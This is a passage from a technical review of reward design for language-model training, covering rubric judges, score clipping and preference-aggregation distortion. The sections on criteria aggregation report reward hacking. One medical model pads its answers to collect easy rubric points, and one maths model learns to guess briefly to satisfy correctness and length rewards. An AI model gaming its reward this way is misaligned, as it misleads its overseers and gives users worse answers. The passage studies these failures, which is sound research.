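The best settings in their search were a = 1, b = 2 and τ = 0. A score of 4 then becomes ln 5, or 1.61, and a score of −6 becomes −12. The function ranks the four responses from the first table in the same order as the log-sigmoid does, again with A barely ahead of B (−8.8 against −9.0). Its slope below the threshold is a constant 2, so it does not meet the fourth Inada condition. It also has no ceiling, and four points above the threshold its slope is 0.2, eleven times that of the log-sigmoid, so it compresses very high scores much less.

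They trained the small model Gemma 2B on a helpfulness reward plus a transformed harmlessness reward. A language-model judge compared the result with a model trained on the plain sum. The win rates below exclude ties.

| Transformation of the harmlessness score | Harmlessness win rate | Ties | Helpfulness win rate | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm above zero, doubled below | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
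| Logarithm above zero only | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| Doubled below zero only | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

The economic part of the proposal, diminishing returns, does not clearly help. On its own, it made the model evade questions, and removing it from the proposal made the model somewhat less harmless but somewhat more helpful. Much of the benefit may come from doubling the penalty for harmful responses. A weighted sum can also put more weight on harmlessness, but the baseline in this comparison weighted the criteria equally, whereas Wang and colleagues tuned the weights in theirs.

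The parameter search also contains an accidental check on noise. With a = 0 and b = 1, the formula reduces to r − τ, which only adds a constant and leaves the ideal policy unchanged. Two models trained with such constants on the helpfulness score (τ = −5 and τ = −3) had harmlessness win rates of 47% and 75% on the test set. The second also had a helpfulness win rate of 52%, so it matched the main result without compression. Differences of this size can evidently arise from the training process, so the experiment is weak evidence for the curve.

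### Rubrics and the judge's confidence

A rubric is a checklist of criteria for a particular prompt, often a dozen or more. A language model acting as judge checks the response against each criterion, and the developer combines the results into a reward. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied scores of the form

D = log P(Yes) − log P(No),

where the probabilities are those of the judge's one-word answer. A score of 20 means that the judge is extremely confident that the response meets the criterion. It doesn't mean that the response meets it extremely well, or that the criterion is important.

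Judges are more decisive about some criteria than others. Fan and colleagues measure this with a criterion's reward gain, Δ_k, which is its average score for responses that meet it minus its average score for responses that don't. For one judge, gains averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9. In an equally weighted average, a criterion with a gain of 30 counts three times as much as one with a gain of 10.

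To see how this affects rankings, they write each score as a baseline, plus the gain if the response truly meets the criterion, plus a residual ε. The baselines cancel when two responses i and j are compared, which leaves three parts:

R_i − R_j = Δ̄(S_i − S_j)/K + (1/K) Σ (Δ_k − Δ̄)(Y_ik − Y_jk) + (1/K) Σ (ε_ik − ε_jk).

K is the number of criteria, S is the number a response meets, Y is 1 if a criterion is met and 0 otherwise, and Δ̄ is the average gain. The first part is the base signal, which depends only on how many more criteria one response meets. The second is the gain imbalance, which favors whichever response meets the criteria with large gains. The third is the difference in residuals.

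A and B from the first table can be treated as a group of two. The gains are 7, 7 and 26, which average 13.3. The base signal favours A by 4.4, the imbalance favours B by 8.4, and the residuals are zero, so B wins by 4. If A had met the third criterion and one other, the imbalance would have widened A's lead.

The same pattern appears in real scores. With Mistral-7B as judge on the PointRubric dataset, raw averages ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better response, and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

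### Equalising the gains

Fan and colleagues shifted and rescaled each criterion's scores so that responses that failed it averaged 0 and those that met it averaged 1, using the true labels to find the gains. This would put A and B in the right order, with scores of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), but it lowered the share of groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%.

They attribute the fall to the residuals. Suppose a judge's scores vary by 2 points for reasons unrelated to whether the response meets the criterion. Rescaling divides this noise by the gain, so a gain of 20 reduces it to 0.1, but a gain of 1 leaves it at 2, which is worth as much as meeting two criteria. Raw averages limit the effect of this noise because they give little weight to criteria on which the judge is undecided, and equalising removes that protection.

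The handling of criteria that all the responses in a group met, or all failed, may also have contributed. These criteria kept their raw scores because there was no gain to calculate. A difference of 3 raw points on a criterion that every response met could then outweigh three criteria on the new scale. At least one criterion kept its raw scores in 27% of PointRubric groups and in 79% of groups in a second dataset, RubricHub-6.

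| Score | Change in accuracy after equalising, four tests |
|---|---|
| Raw | −15.0 to −2.5 points |
| Sigmoid | −5.5 to −0.9 points |
| Yes or no (1 or 0) | −0.7 to +0.7 points |

Sigmoid and yes-or-no scores already lie between 0 and 1, so mixing rescaled and original scores does less damage, which may explain why accuracy fell less with these scores. Sigmoid accuracy still fell in every test, so magnified noise probably contributes too. Equalising may be a poor remedy, but if mixing scales caused some of the fall from 75.3% to 70.3%, equalising itself did less harm than that fall suggests.

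### A clip set by each group's scores

Instead of equalising the gains, Fan and colleagues limit how much any one criterion can contribute. Their method, Dual-Center Clipping (DCC), sets the limits separately for each prompt:

1. Put all the scores for all responses and criteria in order.
2. Try every way of splitting them into a low and a high cluster, and find each cluster's median.
3. Choose the split with the smallest total distance between scores and their cluster's median.
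4. Clip every score to the range between the two medians, then average each response's scores.

The method needs no labels and adapts to a judge whose scores are mostly negative. With few scores, though, an outlier can form its own cluster. If A and B are the only responses, the best split separates the 20 from the other five scores, so the limits are −3 and 20 and B still wins. Adding a third response with scores of 4, −3 and 4 changes the limits to −3 and 4, and A then beats B by 5 to −2.

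With the same limits, C would beat D by 5 to 3, even though D meets more criteria. Like a fixed clip, DCC treats a severe failure as an ordinary one. This is easier to defend for these scores, because −20 indicates the judge's confidence rather than the size of the harm. It would be dangerous for a score that measured severity.

### Tests of the clip

The table shows the percentage of groups that each method ranked entirely correctly. A correct ranking orders responses by the number of criteria they meet, and responses that meet the same number can be in any order. The judges were Mistral-7B and the larger Qwen3.6-27B.

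| Method | PointRubric, Mistral | RubricHub-6, Mistral | PointRubric, Qwen | RubricHub-6, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 75.30 | 14.87 | 84.89 | 36.99 |
| Yes or no | 31.41 | 2.30 | 62.83 | 17.17 |
| Sigmoid | 74.58 | 13.45 | 85.13 | 36.11 |
| DCC | 77.22 | 16.11 | 85.37 | 42.12 |
| Upper limit only | 77.46 | 16.11 | 86.57 | 40.53 |

Yes-or-no scores do badly mainly because they create ties. Adding the sigmoid scores would give the expected number of criteria met if the judges' probabilities were accurate, but the judges were overconfident. Between 57% and 94% of their probabilities were above 0.98 or below 0.02, so the sigmoid lost most of the finer differences. DCC kept about half of the scores inside its limits.

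The improvements vary greatly. Across the four tests, DCC ranked 1,007 of 1,964 groups correctly, compared with 961 for raw scores. Of the 46 extra groups, 29 came from RubricHub-6 with the Qwen judge. The rise from 84.89% to 85.37% is a difference of two groups out of 417. The RubricHub-6 labels came from a model's review rather than from people, so the largest gain partly reflects agreement between models.

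Clipping only from above ranked 1,004 groups correctly, and Fan and colleagues found no significant difference between it and the two-sided clip in any of the four tests. They keep the lower limit as protection against a judge that gives extremely low scores. The evidence is therefore stronger for limiting high scores than for limiting low ones.

On a held-out part of PointRubric, DCC with equal weights was more accurate than raw scores under the Mistral judge (80.23% to 75.82%) but slightly less accurate under Qwen (81.00% to 81.57%). The correct ranking in this test weights "hard" criteria three times as heavily as "soft" ones. Using those same weights in the average lowered the accuracy of raw scores under Qwen to 80.81% and raised that of DCC to 81.38%. The correct weights can make a ranking worse because a criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by its gain, so the official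 weights don't produce the intended proportions.

Fan and colleagues also used the scores to train Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing prompts that had 31 or 32 criteria each. They tested the models on WritingBench, where a separate model grades writing on a scale from 10 to 100, and averaged the results over three training runs.

| Reward | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 43.3 |
| Raw scores | 45.8 |
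| Sigmoid | 48.5 |
| DCC | 52.2 |

The runs for each method differed by less than a point, so this is the clearest result in favour of DCC. GRPO's rescaling would have undone any uniform shrinking of the rewards, so the benefit must come from the changed balance between criteria. Ranking accuracy doesn't explain the benefit well, because sigmoid scores were slightly less accurate than raw scores on RubricHub-6 with the same judge, yet training on them still produced a better writer. With more than thirty criteria, a clip may stop a policy from concentrating on the few where the judge is most confident. Fan and colleagues did not test the upper limit alone in this comparison, so nobody knows whether the lower limit matters in training.

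### Criteria that should not count equally

All these rankings are based on the assumption that a response is better if it meets more criteria, whichever they are. Limiting each criterion's influence brings the reward closer to a count of the criteria met, but that count may be the wrong measure of quality. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that, in a weighted sum, good performance on additional criteria can offset a failure on an essential one.

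*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the consequences in medicine by training Qwen3-4B on rubrics whose criteria were each judged yes or no, so no extreme score could dominate. Another language model then graded the answers on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

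| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, where all in a group must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, all or nothing | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten groups, partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

When the criterion scores were summed, the policy learned to collect easy points. Before training, naming an extra medical item in an answer raised its reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Making answers 42% shorter barely helped, but grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss. Requiring an answer to meet every criterion in a group did no better than giving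 partial credit, so the benefit seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately. Every trained version in the table still scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness.

In writing, the same kind of sum raised appropriateness by 16 points. Fan and colleagues' training experiment was also on writing, so its success doesn't show that counting criteria would be safe in medicine.

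Requiring a response to meet every criterion can also fail if the policy finds an easy way to meet them all occasionally. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens (units of text about the length of a short word).

| Reward | Solved in four attempts | Average length in tokens | Correct and short |
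|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Sum of both | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| Minimum of both (AND) | 21.9% | 9 | 20.5% |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

The sum and the minimum both led the model to guess without working anything out. A guess is always short and sometimes right, so early in training it met both criteria more often than a long solution did. The last row shows that a better policy existed even under the AND rule. The reward in that row was 0 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a correct long one and 1 for a correct short one, so the model could first learn to solve problems and then learn to be brief.

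Reducing the weight of brevity to 0.1 didn't prevent the collapse. In a group with no correct answers, the rewards are then 0 and 0.1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so they get the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* applies a similar gate to rubrics, setting the reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead change the weights during training, raising them for criteria that lag behind and lowering them for those that have levelled off. This prevents easy criteria from dominating, but it can also raise the weight of an unimportant criterion just because it lags behind.

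Someone still has to decide which criteria are essential. Li and colleagues propose a test that needs no human choice. They train the policy briefly on each reward alone and give priority to the reward that moves it least from its starting point, reasoning that a reward which is easy to exploit soon pulls the policy towards strange behaviour. The test gave priority to correctness in every setting they tried, but the other rewards were deliberately simple signals, such as brevity or a negative final answer. With a medical rubric, the test might give priority to a harmless but trivial criterion, if training on it moved the policy even less than training on the criterion about calling an ambulance.

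## Averaging over people who disagree

Reward models usually learn from many people's choices, and those people may want different things. A choice shows which response someone preferred, but not how much they preferred it. This matters if the developer wants to maximize users' average satisfaction, because a response that six out of ten people slightly prefer may be much worse for the other four.

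Suppose each person's utility, or satisfaction with a response, lies between 0 and 1 on a shared scale, and each person follows the Bradley–Terry model, choosing A over B with probability σ(β(u_A − u_B)). The sigmoid compresses each person's utility difference before any averaging across people. This compression doesn't change which response one person prefers, but it can change which response a group prefers on average, as it can with lotteries.

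### Strong and weak preferences in one vote

Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 0.1 and 40% prefer B by 1. B's average utility is higher by 0.34. The table shows how many percentage points each group adds to or subtracts from an even split.

| β | Majority's effect on A's share | Minority's effect on A's share | A's share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.5 | −9.2 | 42% |
| 10 | +13.9 | −20.0 | 44% |
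| 50 | +29.6 | −20.0 | 60% |

With β = 1, the sigmoid is nearly straight over the whole range of preferences, so the minority's effect is about six times the majority's, close to the true ratio of 6.7. With β = 10, the minority's effect is only 1.4 times the majority's, and above about β = 16, the pooled choices wrongly rank A first.

The pooled result gets worse as people choose more consistently (higher β). With β = 1, someone who prefers A by 0.1 picks it 52% of the time, and someone who prefers it by 1 picks it 73% of the time. With β = 50, both pick it at least 99% of the time, so their choices no longer show who cares more.

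### Why a single reward model produces a Borda count

With more than two responses, the fitted rewards also depend on which responses the annotators saw. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) builds on a result by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), who showed that one reward model fitted to people with different preferences ranks responses by their Borda count. In an election, the Borda count gives an option one point for each rival a voter ranks below it. Here, a response's Borda count is its average win rate against the responses it is compared with.

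The reason is short. Let μ(y) be the share of response y among the responses shown to annotators, with the two members of each pair drawn independently. At the best fit, every response x satisfies

Σ μ(y)·σ(r_x − r_y) = Σ μ(y)·P(x beats y).

The right-hand side is x's Borda score. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r_x for every response, so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward.

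Suppose everyone has firm preferences, with 60% of people ranking A above B above C and 40% ranking B above C above A. A is preferred to each of the other responses 60% of the time. If annotators see the three responses equally often, however, B has a Borda score of 0.63 and A has 0.57 (counting a response against itself as a tie), so B gets the higher reward. If C makes up only a tenth of the responses shown and A and B share the rest equally, A leads by 0.555 to 0.505, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

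A strongly held minority preference can affect the result indirectly if the data include responses that the minority ranks between its own favourite and the majority's. The number of such responses depends on which responses the developer chose to show people, and may have little to do with how much the minority cares.

Switching to IPO doesn't avoid this, because its reward is the Borda score itself. Gölz and colleagues note that IPO, DPO and RLHF are therefore equivalent when the policy isn't constrained to stay near a reference model.

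### Measuring the loss

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage with a ratio called distortion:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility achieved.

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that users get a fifth of what they could have had. A method's distortion is its worst result over all possible populations, given unlimited comparisons. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

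(β/2) · (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1).

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 |

Gölz and colleagues consider the middle row plausible and call 2.34 a reasonable worst-case guarantee. A policy that meets this guarantee could still deliver as little as 43% of the possible average utility.

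A population built the way they describe shows why the bound cannot be lower. Let β = 10, and suppose there are many responses and that 4.8% of people value one of them, S, at 1 and the rest at 0. The other 95.2% value S at 0 and everything else at 0.01. S then has an average utility of 0.048, five times that of any other response. But in every pair, each response wins half the time. The data therefore don't show which response is S, and no method can do better than guessing.

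(With several comparisons from each person, a method could look for people whose choices go together. Gölz and colleagues prove that the same bound still applies to any method that rarely picks a response which loses to all its rivals.)

### Where the flattening enters the proof

The factor of five is the ratio of the sigmoid's slope at d = 0 to its average slope between d = 0 and d = 1. With β = 10, the slope of σ(10d) is 2.5 at d = 0 and averages about 0.5 over that range. A weak preference therefore shifts the pooled vote up to five times as much per unit of utility as the strongest possible preference does.

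To turn this into a guarantee, Gölz and colleagues place a straight line above the curve. If a person prefers x to y, the sigmoid lies below its tangent at zero, which has a slope of 2.5. If the person prefers y, it lies below the line joining its values at −1 and 0, which has a slope of 0.5. Because utilities are never negative, both cases fit into a single inequality:

P(x beats y) − ½ ≤ 2.5·u(x) − 0.5·u(y).

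The right-hand side is linear, so the inequality still holds after averaging over people, with average utilities in place of individual ones. If a policy wins at least half its comparisons with the best possible policy, the left-hand side is at least zero, so the policy's average utility must be at least a fifth of the best policy's.

Nash learning from human feedback finds such a policy without having to identify the best rival, because no permitted rival beats the policy it finds more than half the time. The method's distortion exactly matches the lower bound, regardless of how the developer samples the comparisons or how close the policy must stay to the reference model.

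### How far standard training can exceed the bound

Standard RLHF has a weaker guarantee because a Borda score compares two responses only indirectly, through other responses that both were compared with. The proof therefore has to use the inequality twice, which squares the factor. Without a KL limit, the worst-case distortion of RLHF at β = 10 is between 8 and 25.

Chatbot leaderboards use the same fit. In Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models, and the site fits one Bradley–Terry score per model. Gölz and colleagues warn that the top-ranked model could have a much lower average utility than another on the list. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, and Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF can be unbounded when the two members of a pair are not drawn independently.

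A KL limit can make this far worse, because it may force the policy to choose between responses that were rarely compared in the data. The next example follows a construction from their proof, with β = 10 and invented proportions.

| Response | Utility to 1 person in 5,000 | Utility to everyone else | Average utility | Chance of beating Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.022% |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.025% |
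| Z | 0 | 1 | 0.9998 | |

Almost everyone prefers X to Y, but both lose so heavily to Z that the sigmoid gives them almost the same win rate against it. The majority picks X over Z 0.012% of the time and Y over Z 0.005% of the time. The tiny minority's votes for Y more than make up for that difference. If X and Y each make up only one in 50,000 of the responses shown, nearly all their comparisons are with Z, so the reward model scores Y slightly above X (8.33 points below Z, compared with 8.39 for X).

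Suppose the reference model writes X and Y equally often and almost never writes Z. A KL limit of log 2 allows almost all the probability to move to X or to Y, but doesn't allow Z to become common. RLHF moves almost all the probability to Y, for an average utility of 0.0002, whereas X would have given 0.1. The distortion is about 500, while Nash learning's is at most 5. Gölz and colleagues prove more generally that the distortion of RLHF with a KL limit can grow exponentially with β.

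### RLHF with clipped rewards

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace this exponential growth to the mismatch between the distribution of responses that annotators compared and the distribution of responses that the reference model writes. In their analysis, if the two distributions are the same, a version of RLHF that clips the rewards has distortion of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

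If the two distributions differ, let B be an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities under them. In a representative range of KL strengths, the distortion is of order βB, up to logarithmic factors. If a response is 100 times as common in one distribution as in the other, B is at least 4.6. The bound is tight, so some extra loss from mismatch is unavoidable, but it grows only with the logarithm of the mismatch.

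The three-response example behaves similarly even without a clip. The distortion of 500 arises only in the limit where the reference model never writes Z. If the reference model writes Z once in a million responses, RLHF can use the KL allowance to raise the probability of Z to about 7%. The average utility is then 0.113, compared with a best possible 0.128, so the distortion is 1.13. For the distortion to reach about 240, the reference model's probability of writing Z has to fall to e^(−1000). Other examples could be worse at the same mismatch, but this one suggests that the exponential result depends on reference models unlike any in use.

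The example also suggests how clipping can help. If the developer raises every reward more than 5 points below Z's to exactly 5 points below it, X and Y tie. The policy then keeps them equally likely, and in the limiting case the distortion falls from 500 to 2. A floor 9 points below Z's reward would change nothing, because both rewards lie above it. The clip helps here because it removes a small difference between two very low scores, and that difference happens to be wrong. If the reward model had correctly scored X above Y, the same tie would have halved the average utility.

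Gölz and colleagues left open whether ordinary RLHF, with unclipped rewards, is safe when the distributions match. Their only bound for that case was a lower bound of roughly β for large β, and a theorem about clipped rewards doesn't settle the question. In practice, a developer can try to match the distributions by collecting comparisons on responses from the model that training will start from. Comparisons of an older model's responses may not meet this condition.

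### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues ask when pooled choices reveal the right order. They begin with a failure like the first example in this discussion, but without an upper limit on utility. With β = 1, suppose 70% of people prefer an option by 1 and 30% prefer the alternative by M. The option wins at least 51% of comparisons, however large M is, so the standard fit always favours it. With M = 100, choosing it lowers average utility by 29.3. Gölz and colleagues get a finite bound only because they restrict utilities to between 0 and 1.

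Aouad and colleagues explain the failure by treating each person's utility as a weighted sum of features of the response. If the feature differences between paired responses are normally distributed, the standard fit gives a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight in this average is the average slope of the sigmoid at that person's utility gaps, so people who are nearly indifferent get the most weight.

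Under the assumptions Aouad and colleagues make, a person's weight falls roughly in inverse proportion to the strength of their preferences once these are strong, so their total influence levels off. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they conclude that, in the limit, training ignores the people who care most. Someone whose utility gaps have a standard deviation of 10 has about 1.9 times the influence of someone whose gaps have a standard deviation of 1, whereas a true average would give them ten times the influence.

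Their remedy, the sign estimator, changes the loss used to fit the reward model. The usual loss depends on how far apart two scores are, while the new loss counts only how often the order of the scores disagrees with an annotator's choice. For each pair, the new loss is therefore lowest when the scores match the majority's choice.

Pooling people's comparisons gives the right order if their differences from the average are symmetric, meaning that for everyone who likes a response more than average, someone else likes it less than average by the same amount. If two responses have equal average utility, symmetry makes the pooled win rate exactly 50%. Raising one response's average utility raises its win rate, so the majority always favours the response with the higher average. Economic models of consumer choice often assume normally distributed preferences, which are symmetric.

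The assumption fails in the first example. The majority's preference is 0.44 further towards A than the average, and the minority's is 0.66 further towards B. With β = 50, the sign estimator would follow the 60% majority and rank A first, as the standard fit does.

Even under symmetry, the estimator generally recovers only the order of the average utilities, which is not enough for training with a KL penalty. In the weighted-sum model, it also recovers the average person's feature weights up to a common factor, which is enough because a developer can absorb that factor into λ. The estimation error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons, so reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as many comparisons.

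Aouad and colleagues tested the method on simulated people modelled on real ones, without forcing their preferences to be symmetric. Compared with the standard fit, it cut disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. It also reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preferences from 63° to 41°, which is still a large error.

### Different policies for different groups

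All these methods give every user the same policy. But a chatbot with user accounts often has some information about its users, and people within a group may disagree less than users overall. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) lets the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to.

Suppose half of users value one response at 1 and another at 0, and the other half have the opposite values. Any single policy gives an average utility of 0.5. A policy that can distinguish the two halves gives 1, so its distortion, measured against the best single policy, is 0.5.

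Overlapping groups make this harder, because someone like a retired engineer belongs to at least two groups but can receive only one answer. Training separately on each combination of ten groups could require 1,024 policies, most with very little data. GLHF, a method from Brodkey and colleagues, instead keeps one distribution over responses for each group and draws each user's response from a weighted mixture of the distributions for that user's groups. After a comparison, it updates all of those distributions. The final policy is the average over all rounds of training.

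As the data grow, each group's distortion, measured against the best single policy for that group, falls to at most the bound for Nash learning. The amount of data required grows logarithmically with the number of groups and in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. If almost all members of a group share a favourite response and the KL limit permits that response, the group's distortion approaches 1 for any fixed β, so informative groups can have distortion below the worst-case bound.

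Brodkey and colleagues tested this on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They treated each person's rescaled ratings as utilities and generated one comparison per person. They then used ratings held out from training to measure average utility in six overlapping groups, one containing everyone and the others defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing sixteen personas. The table shows the average distortion in the worst-off group.

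| Method | Coffee | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF treating everyone as one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The second row shows that the benefit comes from using the groups, not from the training procedure. In the coffee test, the two methods that ignored groups raised the population's average utility but lowered it for several subgroups, so in the worst-off group they did worse than serving coffee at random. GLHF improved on random choice there by only 0.04. Random choice did badly in the second test partly because two of the six explanations were wrong.

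In these runs people always chose the response they had rated higher, which corresponds to an infinite β. The theory guarantees nothing in that case. With β = 4 it guarantees 2.07, and GLHF achieved 1.09 for coffee, compared with 1.27 for Nash learning. Ordinary populations may therefore be much easier than the ones in the proofs. However, Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at part of the data, and they did not compare their method with standard RLHF.

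### A common scale for different people

The guarantees for average utility also require everyone to have the same β. Suppose two people each choose A over B 73% of the time. One may have β = 10 and prefer A by 0.1, while the other has β = 1 and prefers it by 1. The second cares ten times as much but answers less consistently for a given strength of preference. We could not tell them apart from any number of choices between A and B. Assuming a shared β removes this ambiguity, because inconsistent choices can then only come from a weak preference.

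With a single comparison per person, we can't even tell how consistent anyone is. Gölz and colleagues ask whether a little more information would make it possible to beat their lower bound. The payments that Whitfill and Slocum asked about are one candidate, but £10 means less to a rich person than to a poor one, so averaging payments would need its own assumption about how to compare people.
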